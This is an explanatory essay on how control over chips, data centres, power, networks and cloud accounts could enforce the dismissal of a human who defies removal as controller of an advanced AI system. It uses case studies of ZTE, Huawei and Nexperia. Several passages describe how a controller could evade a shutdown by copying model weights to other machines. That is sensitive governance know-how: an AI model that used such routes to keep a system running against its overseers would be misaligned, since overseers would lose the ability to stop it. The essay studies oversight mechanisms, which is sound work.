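# Physical leverage over data centres and chips as a means of removing those who control advanced AI

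## What it takes to remove an AI controller who refuses to leave

Advanced AI systems run on specialised chips in large data centres, and a fairly small number of companies and governments can interrupt the supply of those chips or of the electricity and network links they need. Physical leverage is the ability to stop or take over any of these things. Governments already use it in trade policy when they restrict chip exports. It could also be used more narrowly, to enforce the dismissal of someone who has lost the right to run an AI system but keeps running it.

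Suppose an international council has the power, under its founding treaty, to dismiss the director of an advanced AI project, and votes to do so by the required majority. The director calls the vote a mistake and refuses to leave. The council has no way to enforce its decision, because she has the administrator passwords, most of the engineers side with her, and only her staff can log in to the machines that store the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model.

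The director is the system's controller, the person or body that decides how to train, run and use it. A chief executive, a board, a state agency or a trustee acting for others can also be the controller. The council's vote is a formal removal, a decision under the governing rules that the controller must give up control. Removal is effective only when the old controller no longer directs the system and a lawful successor does. A formal removal may not lead to an effective one, even in an ordinary company. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, and he was back within a week. A backstop is a means of enforcing a formal removal when the controller defies it.

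When an ordinary company dismisses a chief executive who refuses to leave, the state can enforce the decision. A court can order him out, the bank will take instructions from his successor, and police can remove him as a last resort. An AI controller whose duty is to act for all of humanity has no equivalent state above her, and no world police force or bailiff exists to enforce a decision made in humanity's name. Even the International Court of Justice, whose judgments bind the states that appear before it, depends on the UN Security Council for enforcement, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto action.

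The council would therefore have to ask for help, perhaps from the government of the country where the machines are or the company that operates them. The director can ask them too, and she can tell a friendly government that the council has betrayed its mandate and that she still upholds it. Since no court can settle that dispute for everyone, the government may believe whichever side suits it.

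### Stopping a system is different from replacing its controller

Whoever helps the council might shut down the system, leave the director in control but with fewer or older machines, or install her successor. Only installing her successor amounts to effective removal.

Stopping the system does not by itself put a successor in charge, mainly because weights are easy to copy. If a government seizes the director's data centre but she has sent a copy of the weights elsewhere, she can start the system again on other machines, which may be very hard to find. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that an individual copy of a model needs relatively little compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. The successor may also find that the weights on the seized disks are encrypted with passwords it does not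 have, and that the people who know how to operate the system have stayed at home or remained loyal to the director.

A director who escapes with a copy of the weights keeps the system roughly as it stood that day but loses most of the means to improve it. Running a few copies takes little compute, while serving millions of users or training the next model takes tens of thousands of chips. Whether the council could accept that outcome depends on how much harm a few copies can do. Copies of a commercial chatbot may not do much, but copies of a system that can break into other computers could do far more.

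A shutdown, or the threat of one, can also help remove a controller indirectly, as a bargaining tool. Staff, investors and customers all lose when the system is down, and they may press the controller to leave so that the compute is restored. For this to work, whoever controls the shutdown must credibly promise to restore service under a successor, and must tolerate the damage in the meantime. The damage is harder to tolerate when more hospitals, firms and ministries rely on the system, and a defiant controller may be counting on that.

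### Why the hardware is easier to reach than the model

Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms and trained models. They were writing about regulation, and each property applies a little differently when the aim is to remove a particular controller.

Outsiders can often find large data centres. Sastry and colleagues described AI supercomputers with tens of thousands of chips, using up to dozens of megawatts, in buildings the size of several football fields. Sites have grown much larger since then. Colossus 1 in Memphis, which the AI developer xAI built before its merger with SpaceX and which SpaceX now rents out, has more than 300 megawatts of capacity. The research institute Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits in its *AI data centers* project to track 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. But learning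 which model runs inside a data centre requires a report from its owner, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. A dismissing body needs that report if it wants to cut off only one system.

Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, most crudely by unplugging the network or the power. Even a hacker who gets in loses access once the owner notices. A compute cutoff (refusing a controller further use of compute) depends on this property, which helps the dismissing body when a third party holds the chips but protects the controller when she owns them.

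Because compute is quantifiable, an outsider can check whether a partial cut has happened by counting chips and looking up their performance. A government could order a controller to cut her capacity to a tenth and have some means of verifying that she had. Nobody can count copies of a model this way. The paper rates trained models low on detectability and quantifiability and only medium on excludability, while it rates compute high on all four properties.

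The last property is concentration of supply. A few companies dominate the design of AI chips, their manufacture, and the production of the most advanced chipmaking tools, and none has a rival that could quickly replace it.

### From chip-making tools to the cloud account

Chip-making tools are the part of the supply chain furthest from the controller. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. ASML can refuse to sell them, and governments with authority over its exports can block sales. Stopping sales takes years to have an effect, since factories can keep using the tools they have and data centres can keep using the chips they have already bought. It is also hard to target one controller this way, because a factory short of tools makes fewer chips for all its customers. The threat therefore matters mainly against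 a state that controls an AI system and has its own chip industry.

A refusal to deliver finished chips can target a single buyer. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the American company Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, as reported in *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos* by the Costa Rican newspaper La Nación. The memory comes largely from two South Korean firms. There are therefore few supplier states, meaning states whose law governs the export of chips or of the tools that make them.

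A controller who gets no more chips can keep the old ones running but falls behind over months and years. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the world's whole stock grows at that rate, a developer whose fleet stays the same size will have two fifths of its original share after a year. The developer could not easily get chips elsewhere. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that chip production is limiting the whole industry and that new factories take years to build.

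Smuggling is the obvious way around restrictions on chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip) smuggled into China up to the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The estimate is rough, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, but even the low end would be enough for a serious developer. A lone controller on the run would have a harder time getting smuggled chips than buyers in a country of China's size.

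Threatening to withhold future chips can also affect how existing ones are used. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes an American rule of 16 November 2026 that requires suppliers to get a licence before sending chips to any foreign data centre that rents Chinese companies more than a small cluster, roughly 760 H100s' worth. Existing providers have ninety days to get licences or face limits on later deliveries. A Malaysian data centre operator that wants chips next year therefore has a reason to turn away a tenant this year. ChinaTalk treats enforcement as an open question, but a supplier state could in principle use the same method against a dismissed controller who rents chips abroad. A more direct method would be to use chips that stop working unless their permission is periodically renewed.

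Action against the data centre itself works faster, within days or weeks. The owner can lock the doors, and the host state (the state where the building stands) can send in police or court officers. Entry takes hours, but getting the order for it may take weeks if the controller contests it, and she can use those weeks to copy the weights. Once she has lost a large site, she would have to rent, because she cannot quickly build another. The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, but even the fastest builders have needed more than a few months.

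Cutting off electricity is quicker still. A utility, a grid operator or the host state can disconnect a site, which then stops within minutes or when its emergency generators run out of fuel. But many data centres are ceasing to depend on the grid. The Standard's *Musk's SpaceX strikes data center deal with Anthropic* reports that xAI, which first ran Colossus 1, installed dozens of gas turbines to power it. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of gas capacity planned for data centres' own use, enough for 65% of American homes. Much of that may never be built. Where it is, a utility can no longer turn the site off, but the gas supplier can. The host state still has power over both the site and its gas supplier.

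Cutting the network also takes minutes, and telecom carriers or the host state can do it. Users and remote staff immediately lose access to the system. But the chips keep running, so a controller inside the building could continue training a model with the data already there.

The cloud account is the layer closest to the controller. A cloud provider, which rents out compute in data centres it operates, can suspend one customer in minutes without affecting others at the same site. Suspension requires no police and does not damage the machines. However, the provider's contract may forbid it or require notice, so suspending the account lawfully can take months. A provider that keeps to a long notice period gives the controller time to move, while one that does not may have to defend itself in court, with the council's decision as its justification.

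States hold the slow levers, while private companies hold several of the quick ones. A body trying to remove a controller would want a quick lever, because delay helps anyone who can copy the model's weights. Its chance of finding one depends largely on who owns the machines the controller uses.

### Who owns the machines, and where they stand

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. *Who owns the world's compute?*, also by Epoch AI, reports that Google is the largest owner, with about a quarter of all compute sold since 2022. Around three quarters of Google's share is chips it designed itself, so a refusal by Nvidia to supply chips would hurt Google less than the others, but a halt at TSMC would still be serious.

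The companies that develop the best-known models mostly do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes where they got it.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025, in H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Source of the compute |
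|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google; from 2026 also from SpaceX and CoreWeave |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | Parent company, Meta |
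| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | Parent company, SpaceX |

If a controller rents her computing power, the provider can cut her off within minutes. The effect depends on how many providers she has. The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* lists Anthropic's agreements with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Fluidstack and SpaceX. If one of them cut Anthropic off, it would lose only part of its computing power, though that part could be large. Epoch AI estimates that a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about two fifths of Anthropic's total in the table.

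A controller who is cut off from one data centre may be able to find replacement capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* notes that a lot of AI compute is not held by the top developers, although their share is rising. Some of it can become available to a new user quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 site, which had over 220,000 Nvidia chips, and expected to have the capacity within a month. Three months earlier Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had written that Anthropic "hates Western Civilization". If SpaceX would rent to a company Musk had publicly attacked, a dismissed controller with money could hope to find a provider too. But Anthropic was in good standing, and a provider that rented to a controller whose dismissal was plainly valid would run legal risks that SpaceX did not.

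Contracts limit the landlord's power and affect when it can be used. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI could be worth up to $120.5 billion and run to 2029, according to a Russian-language account of its stock-market filing, *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска будет обслуживать Anthropic* (2026). But the binding initial periods end in January and March 2027, and from then on either side can terminate with ninety days' written notice. A landlord could use this right to put pressure on a controller, but the notice period would make it hard to take the controller by surprise.

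Cloud providers also seem better placed than the police, or any other outsider who might cut a controller off, to keep the system running for a successor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already offer Anthropic's models to their own customers, and Epoch AI notes that a developer may lack operational control over this kind of compute. A provider would still need the legal right to use the weights, and probably some of the developer's engineers.

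Some AI developers belong to the company that owns their data centres. Google can deprive the head of Google DeepMind of compute as easily as Amazon can deprive Anthropic. But if the controller is Google's own management, no cloud provider stands above it, and a body trying to dismiss that management would have to rely on the utility, the host state and the chip suppliers. Standalone AI companies are rarely in this position. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* names xAI, before SpaceX acquired it, as the only major one that owned most of the compute it used. It also says that investors or property developers own some data centres jointly with the AI company, and that others serve as collateral for loans, so partners and lenders may have influence that a table of owners does not show.

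The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* describes Anthropic's early talks to lease up to one gigawatt directly from a data-centre developer, as part of an effort to rely less on cloud providers. A landlord would have to evict a tenant that runs its own machines, whereas a cloud provider can simply close an account. Anthropic presumably has commercial reasons for leasing directly, but doing so would make any future controller of the company harder to remove.

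Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, from customs and production records, that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Its earlier count of large chip clusters gave similar proportions for May 2025, about three quarters and 15%. The American share seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch AI's yearly figures, puts it at 78% for the first half of 2026. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites Oxford researchers who found that only 32 countries host the kind of data centres that advanced AI development needs.

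For the council in the example, the United States would therefore probably be both host state and supplier state. The council could reach nearly every layer with American help. If the United States refused, the council might still persuade a cloud provider to act, but that provider would very likely also be an American company, subject to American courts. If the US government wanted to remove the director against the council's wishes, it could use the same leverage just as effectively.

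So the existence of physical leverage does little to settle whether a controller can be removed. Assessing an actual confrontation requires more specific questions. What did the party with the leverage cut off: tools, chips, a building, power, the network or an account? How quickly did the cut take effect, and how much warning did the controller have? What alternatives did the controller have, such as another provider, a stock of chips or a friendly state? Did control pass to a lawful successor, or did the system only stop or shrink? Who could overrule the party that made the cut?

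## ZTE in 2018: a ban on American components that replaced a company's board

In April 2018 the US government cut off the supply of American parts to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms networks and smartphones. By the time it restored supply three months later, ZTE had a new board and new senior managers. This is a rare example of a supplier state using its control over components to change who runs a company, though the case did not involve AI.

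### From a broken settlement to a shutdown

The dispute began with ZTE's sales to Iran and North Korea. In March 2017 the company admitted 380 violations of US export rules and agreed to civil and criminal penalties of about $1.19 billion. It had also obstructed the investigation. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, and its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018) describes a team of ZTE employees whose job was to destroy or remove records of business with Iran, and who faced a penalty of about $150,000 for talking about it.

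Under the 2017 settlement, the bureau suspended two penalties for seven years: $300 million of the fine and a denial order, which bars a company from obtaining American goods, software and technology. The bureau could impose both if ZTE broke the terms, for instance by lying to the government.

ZTE broke the terms of its settlement by giving false assurances about staff discipline. In two letters, it had told the government that it had punished, or soon would punish, 39 employees involved in the violations. When the bureau asked for details in February 2018, ZTE admitted that it had not sent the promised letters of reprimand and had paid all but one of those employees their 2016 bonuses. The company asked for time to investigate, arguing that it would not have risked a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" to spare a few people's bonuses. Richard Majauskas, the official who decided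 the case, answered that ZTE's reasons made no difference, and on 15 April he activated the denial order until March 2025.

In a statement five days later, ZTE (2018) called the penalty unfair, pointed out that it had reported the false statements itself, and threatened to go to court. On 9 May, 24 days after the order, ZTE's *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) told investors that the company's main operations had stopped. ZTE still had enough cash, but no supplier could lawfully sell it the American parts it needed.

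### How a denial order reaches sellers everywhere

A denial order works mainly by restricting suppliers, because US officials cannot stop a company in Shenzhen from ordering parts. The April order barred anyone from exporting or re-exporting items covered by US export rules to ZTE, financing such a purchase or otherwise helping ZTE to get them. According to the law firm Foley Hoag (2018), the ban applied to sellers worldwide and to American parts that had already left the United States. It also covered foreign-made products with American content, according to an article on the legal news site JD Supra, and even common off-the-shelf components, according to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Suspends Export Privileges of Chinese Telecom Giant ZTE* (2018). A German or Taiwanese distributor that supplied ZTE anyway would have risked fines and losing its own access to American goods, which is worth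 far more to most electronics firms than one customer.

ZTE could not replace the parts in time. Its fibre-optic networks depended on American components, and its phones used American chips and the Android operating system (Zhang and Mcmorrow, 2018). Another supplier's chip rarely fits a finished design, so switching would have meant redesigning and retesting whole products. The bureau had warned ZTE on 13 March that it proposed to activate the order, which left the company only a month to stockpile parts.

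The order also barred anyone from installing, maintaining, repairing or testing American-made equipment that ZTE already had. Against an AI developer, this clause might matter sooner than the ban on sales, because a large data centre needs constant repairs and software updates.

The ban applied to ZTE regardless of who ran it, so a new chief executive would have been just as short of parts as the old one until the bureau lifted the order. If the council in the earlier example got a supplier state to issue such an order against its dismissed director, it would need that state's help again to restore supply once her successor took over.

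### Trump's reversal and the June settlement

Chinese officials objected to the ban during trade talks in Beijing in early May. On 13 May President Trump wrote on Twitter that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, were working together to get ZTE back into business. Radical Compliance's *FAQs on ZTE's Compliance Settlement* quotes the end of the message, where Trump complained of "too many jobs in China lost" and said the Commerce Department had been given instructions.

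The department and ZTE agreed new terms on 7 June, and the deadlines ran from the following day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement* (2018) required ZTE to pay $1 billion within 60 days and to place $400 million in a locked escrow account at an American bank within 90 days. ZTE would lose the $400 million if it broke the agreement during the next ten years. Within 30 days, it had to replace the entire boards of ZTE and a subsidiary, ZTE Kangxun, and dismiss every manager at or above senior vice president, along with any other executive responsible for the violations. It could not rehire them.

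The bureau would also choose an outside compliance coordinator to monitor ZTE's exports for ten years. ZTE would pay for the coordinator and a staff of at least six. The coordinator would report equally to ZTE's chief executive, its board and the bureau, but only the bureau could dismiss the coordinator. ZTE gave up its right to challenge the agreement in court. If it broke the terms again before June 2028, the bureau could impose a new ten-year ban, which ZTE could not appeal.

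The Bureau of Industry and Security lifted the original ban on 13 July 2018, 89 days after imposing it. The law firm Thompson Hine (2018) had listed replacing the board among the conditions for lifting the ban, but the settlement and the bureau's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) make lifting it conditional only on the two payments. The bureau could still have cut ZTE off again if the company had missed the 30-day deadline for changing its leadership.

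Members of Congress from both parties thought Trump had been too lenient with ZTE. Senators amended the annual defence bill to block the settlement, and The Express Tribune reported in June 2018 that they cited intelligence warnings about the company. The Senate passed its version, but the two chambers still had to agree on a common text, as ZTE (2018) told investors on 20 June. Negotiators dropped the amendment, and the act Trump signed in August left the settlement in place and restricted the US government's own purchases of ZTE equipment.

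This episode gives reason to doubt that an American export ban could reliably enforce a dismissal. Majauskas had imposed the ban for stated violations, after notice and a chance to reply. Trump reversed course during trade negotiations with China, citing Chinese jobs. A dismissed AI director backed by a powerful government could hope for similar treatment.

### New directors, same shareholders

The US government demanded that ZTE replace its board but did not choose the new directors. The shareholders did, mainly Zhongxingxin, a holding company with 30.34% of ZTE's shares. ZTE's *Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Association and the Rules of Procedure* (2018) shows that Zhongxingxin nominated all eight candidates. Three of them held posts at Zhongxingxin's direct or indirect shareholders, including Li Zixue, the Communist Party secretary of a microelectronics institute in Xi'an. A fourth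 had been a director and deputy general manager of ZTE in the late 1990s.

The shareholders voted on 29 June, and all 14 old directors resigned the same day, according to ZTE (2018). Li won the votes of 97.6% of the shares represented and became chairman. ZTE's *Announcement on Resolutions of the 2017 Annual General Meeting* (2018) records that under 37% of all shares were represented, so Zhongxingxin held more than four fifths of the votes and could have decided the result alone. Smaller investors also backed Li, with 87% of their shares. The meeting also amended the company's articles, which had required a chairman to have served three years as a ZTE director or senior officer. Li had spent his career at the Xi'an institute, and with the whole leadership leaving, the old rule would have excluded almost everyone who could still take the post.

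The new chief executive, Xu Ziyang, came from inside the company. He had been its managing director for Europe, as SiliconANGLE (2018) reported.

The shareholders had good reason to go along with this. ZTE halted trading in its Hong Kong shares on 17 April, and its *Inside Information Announcement and Resumption of Trading* (2018) set 13 June for the restart, so shareholders could not sell on the exchange for eight weeks. The price then fell by about 40%, according to TelecomLead's *ZTE heads for stormy AGM on June 29, names new directors* (2018). Another long ban could have wiped out their investment. Giving up the directors was a much smaller loss, especially as the shareholders could choose the next ones.

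Whether this was an effective removal depends on who controlled ZTE. If the directors and senior managers did, then those in control left, and successors elected under the company's own rules took over a business that could operate again. But if Zhongxingxin was the controller, it remained in control and picked a new team.

Events at ZTE also happened in a different order from the council's case. The council votes first and then looks for someone to enforce its decision, whereas nobody entitled to dismiss ZTE's board had tried to do so before the United States demanded it. The United States therefore made the decision and enforced it, and the shareholders' vote gave it legal form.

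### Huawei kept its leaders and built its own supply

Huawei, ZTE's larger Chinese rival, came under similar pressure in May 2019, when the Commerce Department put it on a blacklist called the Entity List. Suppliers then needed a licence to sell it American technology. In 2020 the department extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools. TSMC, which manufactured Huawei's most advanced chips, stopped deliveries that September.

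The measures hurt Huawei, whose revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone brand. But its founder, Ren Zhengfei, remained chief executive, and the company turned to Chinese suppliers. In 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made in China.

By 2026 Huawei was China's leading hope for replacing Nvidia's AI chips. At its September conference it claimed to have deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes", systems that link hundreds of its Ascend chips to work as one machine. It expects the next chip, the Ascend 960, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, notes that even the chips Huawei has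 in development are individually less powerful than the best that Nvidia sells today. Linking so many chips partly makes up for this.

Huawei also admits that it cannot make enough AI chips to meet demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance* reported that the company planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. Dies are the pieces of silicon inside the chips, and the flagship 910C uses two. The same report called the share of usable chips coming off the production lines disappointing. Six years after losing TSMC as a supplier, Huawei is still behind, but it is selling AI chips in quantity under leaders whom Washington had no part in choosing.

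### Why ZTE gave way and Huawei did not

Huawei had about sixteen months between its listing and the end of TSMC's deliveries, and it used them to stockpile chips. ZTE received formal notice a month before its order, which took effect as soon as it was issued.

Huawei also had better substitutes within reach. It already designed many of its own chips, so it mainly lacked a factory to make them, and it found one in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. ZTE bought American-designed chips and had no comparable design business to fall back on. Even Huawei took years to switch, and in the meantime it relied on its stockpiles and whatever older technology it could still buy under licence.

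The Chinese government supported both ZTE and Huawei. The June meeting that elected ZTE's new board also approved applications for credit of 30 billion yuan from the Bank of China and $6 billion from the China Development Bank, both state-owned. Loans could not produce American components within weeks, however, and Xi's access to Trump rescued the company. Huawei had years to use state support to build factories and win customers. MEXC News reports that Beijing has blocked or discouraged Chinese firms from buying Nvidia's products, which leaves more of the market to Huawei and other domestic suppliers.

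Finally, ZTE could comply with the American demands, which specified sums and dates, and it knew that supply would resume once it had paid. Trump at times suggested that Huawei might form part of a trade deal, but the American government never published terms for taking it off the list. American officials objected to Huawei's ties to the Chinese state and to its place in other countries' phone networks, and a new board would not have changed either. Huawei's leaders had no reason to think that resigning would restore the supply of chips.

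Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. Someone who controlled an advanced AI and had a large data centre would resemble Huawei in having a stockpile, since her chips would already be installed. Outside China, though, she would struggle to find substitutes for any new chips she was denied.

The demand is also harder to meet when the person who must go is the one who decides whether to comply. ZTE's directors did not have to agree to their own dismissal, because Zhongxingxin could outvote them and wanted the parts back. An AI director who holds the passwords may have nobody above her with that power, and she may prefer keeping an ageing system to giving it up. A ban could then remove her only through pressure from her staff and investors.

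## Nexperia in 2025 and 2026: a host state and a court take control of a chipmaker

In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam suspended the chief executive of Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, and gave the owner's votes to an independent administrator. The Dutch authorities went further than Washington had with ZTE, whose own shareholders chose the new board after Washington cut off the company's parts. Few host states have come so close to an effective removal, but the Dutch authorities never gained control of the plants in China, which had handled most of Nexperia's output.

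Nexperia makes simple chips, such as transistors, that carmakers and electronics firms buy in bulk. It was once part of Philips. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics group, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, ran Nexperia as chief executive.

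Nexperia makes silicon wafers at factories in Hamburg and Manchester, then cuts them into chips, packages them and tests them at plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines. Before the dispute, about 70% of shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to the head of the Chinese unit, cited in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

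Nexperia had been discussing security concerns with the Dutch government since late 2023. In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on the Entity List, the blacklist it had used against Huawei. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended the list's restrictions to any company at least half owned by a company on it, which included Nexperia. The Dutch minister of economic affairs, Vincent Karremans, intervened the next day.

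### The minister's order and the court's measures

Karremans used the Goods Availability Act of 1952. Its second article, quoted in questions to him from members of the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2025), lets any minister issue an order if he judges it necessary to keep goods available in preparation for emergencies. Karremans did not need a complaint from the company or a court's permission. Anyone affected could object to the ministry and then, under general Dutch administrative law, go to court.

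Yicai Global reported that the order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff for a year. Karremans could block decisions that might harm the company's production capacity, knowledge or continuity. He kept the order secret until it leaked on 12 October, and gave parliament his reasons two days later in the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). In a second letter with the same title, dated 19 November, the ministry denied that the state had taken over the company. Karremans described his role as supervisory and pointed out that the order applied to the company, not to Zhang personally, so he had no power to dismiss Zhang, though he could stop him from moving a production line out of Hamburg.

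The dismissal, or something close to it, came from the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes about how companies are run. Under Dutch law, a company, its larger shareholders or a trade union can ask the chamber for an inquiry. Nexperia itself applied, represented by several directors. The company's chief legal officer, Ruben Lichtenberg, was among the executives who filed the request hours after the minister's order, according to *Nexperia Execs Seek Court Order to Shift Wingtech’s Control of Dutch Unit* (Peng, 2025).

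The chamber suspended Zhang and put Wingtech's shares under a trustee that same day, 1 October, before hearing his side. It held a hearing on 6 October and confirmed the measures the next day, as Caixin Global (2025) reported. It also appointed a non-executive director with a casting vote.

To get these measures, the directors only had to show valid reasons to doubt that Nexperia was being run properly, not prove mismanagement. The law firm AMS Advocaten's *Nexperia* lists the two reasons the chamber provisionally accepted: Zhang's conflict of interest and a lack of proper governance. Just Auto reported that Zhang owned a Shanghai factory that supplied wafers to Nexperia, so he was on both sides of those purchases.

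Wingtech could appeal the measures only to the Dutch Supreme Court, which reviews points of law and does not rehear the facts. According to Just Auto, it appealed on 26 November, arguing that the first decisions, made within a single day, were procedurally flawed, partly because of the Dutch state's role. Under the inquiry procedure, Wingtech can also ask the chamber to lift or change the measures if circumstances change.

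The two interventions redistributed the powers over Nexperia as follows.

| Power | Who held it before | Who held it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Running the company from Nijmegen | Zhang, as chief executive | Interim managers |
| Deciding a split vote on the board | The existing board | The director appointed by the court |
| Voting the shares | Yuching Holding, a Wingtech company | An administrator appointed by the court, for all shares but one |
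| Owning the shares | Yuching Holding | Yuching Holding |
| Blocking transfers of production and technology | Nexperia's management and owner | The minister as well, until 19 November 2025; since then he has only a right to be told |
| Running the Chinese plants | Nexperia's head office | In practice, the local management |

Yuching kept one share so that it could still attend shareholders' meetings and receive the information due to shareholders, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains. The administrator's votes prevented Wingtech from electing Zhang or an ally of his to the board, which it could have tried if the court had only suspended Zhang.

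This effectively, though provisionally, removed Zhang from control of the business in Europe and Southeast Asia, where managers with a court's authority now directed it. The chamber can permanently dismiss a director or annul company decisions only after an inquiry has established mismanagement. It ordered that inquiry on 11 February 2026, kept all its measures in place and announced that it would appoint two investigators.

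### China's export ban and the shortage of chips

China responded within days, on 4 October, by requiring the Chinese plants to get licences for deliveries to customers. The chamber had not yet confirmed its measures. Exports stopped at first. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reported that Honda had to halt production of some cars, and Jacobs's *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff* reported that Nissan cut output at two factories.

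Karremans had tried to avoid such damage. He told the Tweede Kamer in written answers that he had weighed scenarios beforehand and drafted the order so that normal production and exports could continue. But he could not force China to let the chips out. In the Tweede Kamer, a member of the small opposition party Volt compared him to a driver who had floored the accelerator but forgotten to update his navigation.

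The dispute eased largely through talks between the United States and China. Trump and Xi met at the end of October, and the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year. On 1 November the two governments announced that exports of Nexperia's chips from China would resume, with companies able to apply for exemptions.

Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 46 days after China's export measure. He told parliament that China appeared to be granting permits and that a suspension would help the talks. He also relied on the court's measures, which remained in force, and saw no sign that Nexperia was still doing what had alarmed him. The company still had to inform him if it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

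The suspension of the minister's order did not return Nexperia to its Chinese owner, although some news reports, including Jacobs's, described it that way. Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order* reported Wingtech's complaint that the court ruling still kept it from full control. Beijing had obtained the suspension of the only measure that a minister could suspend. China indicated that the court ruling also had to be settled before chip supplies could stabilise, according to Just Auto, but Karremans answered such demands by stressing that the courts were independent. A council that wants a dismissal to survive foreign pressure might therefore prefer a court's order to a minister's, provided the government respects its courts.

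### Why control in Nijmegen did not extend to Dongguan

The new managers in Nijmegen soon lost contact with the Chinese unit. They said that from 13 October they could no longer guarantee the quality or authenticity of products from the Chinese plants. On 29 October they confirmed that they had stopped sending wafers to those plants (Caixin Global, 2025), and they accused the Chinese unit of ignoring instructions.

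In doing so, head office used a supply cutoff of its own. The Dongguan plant could not package chips without wafers, which normally came from Europe. But within days the Chinese unit assured customers that it had contingency plans and new sources, according to Cheng (2025), in *Nexperia's China unit pledges stable chip supply despite Dutch headwinds*. It worked with Chinese manufacturers on larger, 12-inch wafers, and made its first trial production runs in July and August 2026. Its management said it went from the cutoff to mass production in less than 11 months, according to Zhang (2026), in *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily. By September it expected all three of its main product lines to have an entirely Chinese supply chain by the end of the year. These are the unit's own claims, and they don't show how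 many chips it sells, but the cutoff did not bring the unit back under head office's control.

A Dutch court can replace Nexperia's management in Nijmegen, but the staff in Dongguan work in China for subsidiaries formed under Chinese law. If a plant manager there refuses an order, head office needs a Chinese court or the Chinese police to remove him. Chinese companies also validate documents with official seals, so whoever holds the seal can often act for the company. In a May 2026 statement, Nexperia complained about the Chinese unit's conduct over seals and about bank accounts that head office had not authorised. Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026) reports that Nexperia's requests to its Chinese subsidiaries for financial information received no substantive response.

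After losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, Nexperia removed them from its books with effect from 1 October 2025 and recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Its revenue for 2025 was nearly unchanged at $2.04 billion, and it made an operating profit of about $414 million before those losses. Wingtech's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 93% lower than a year earlier.

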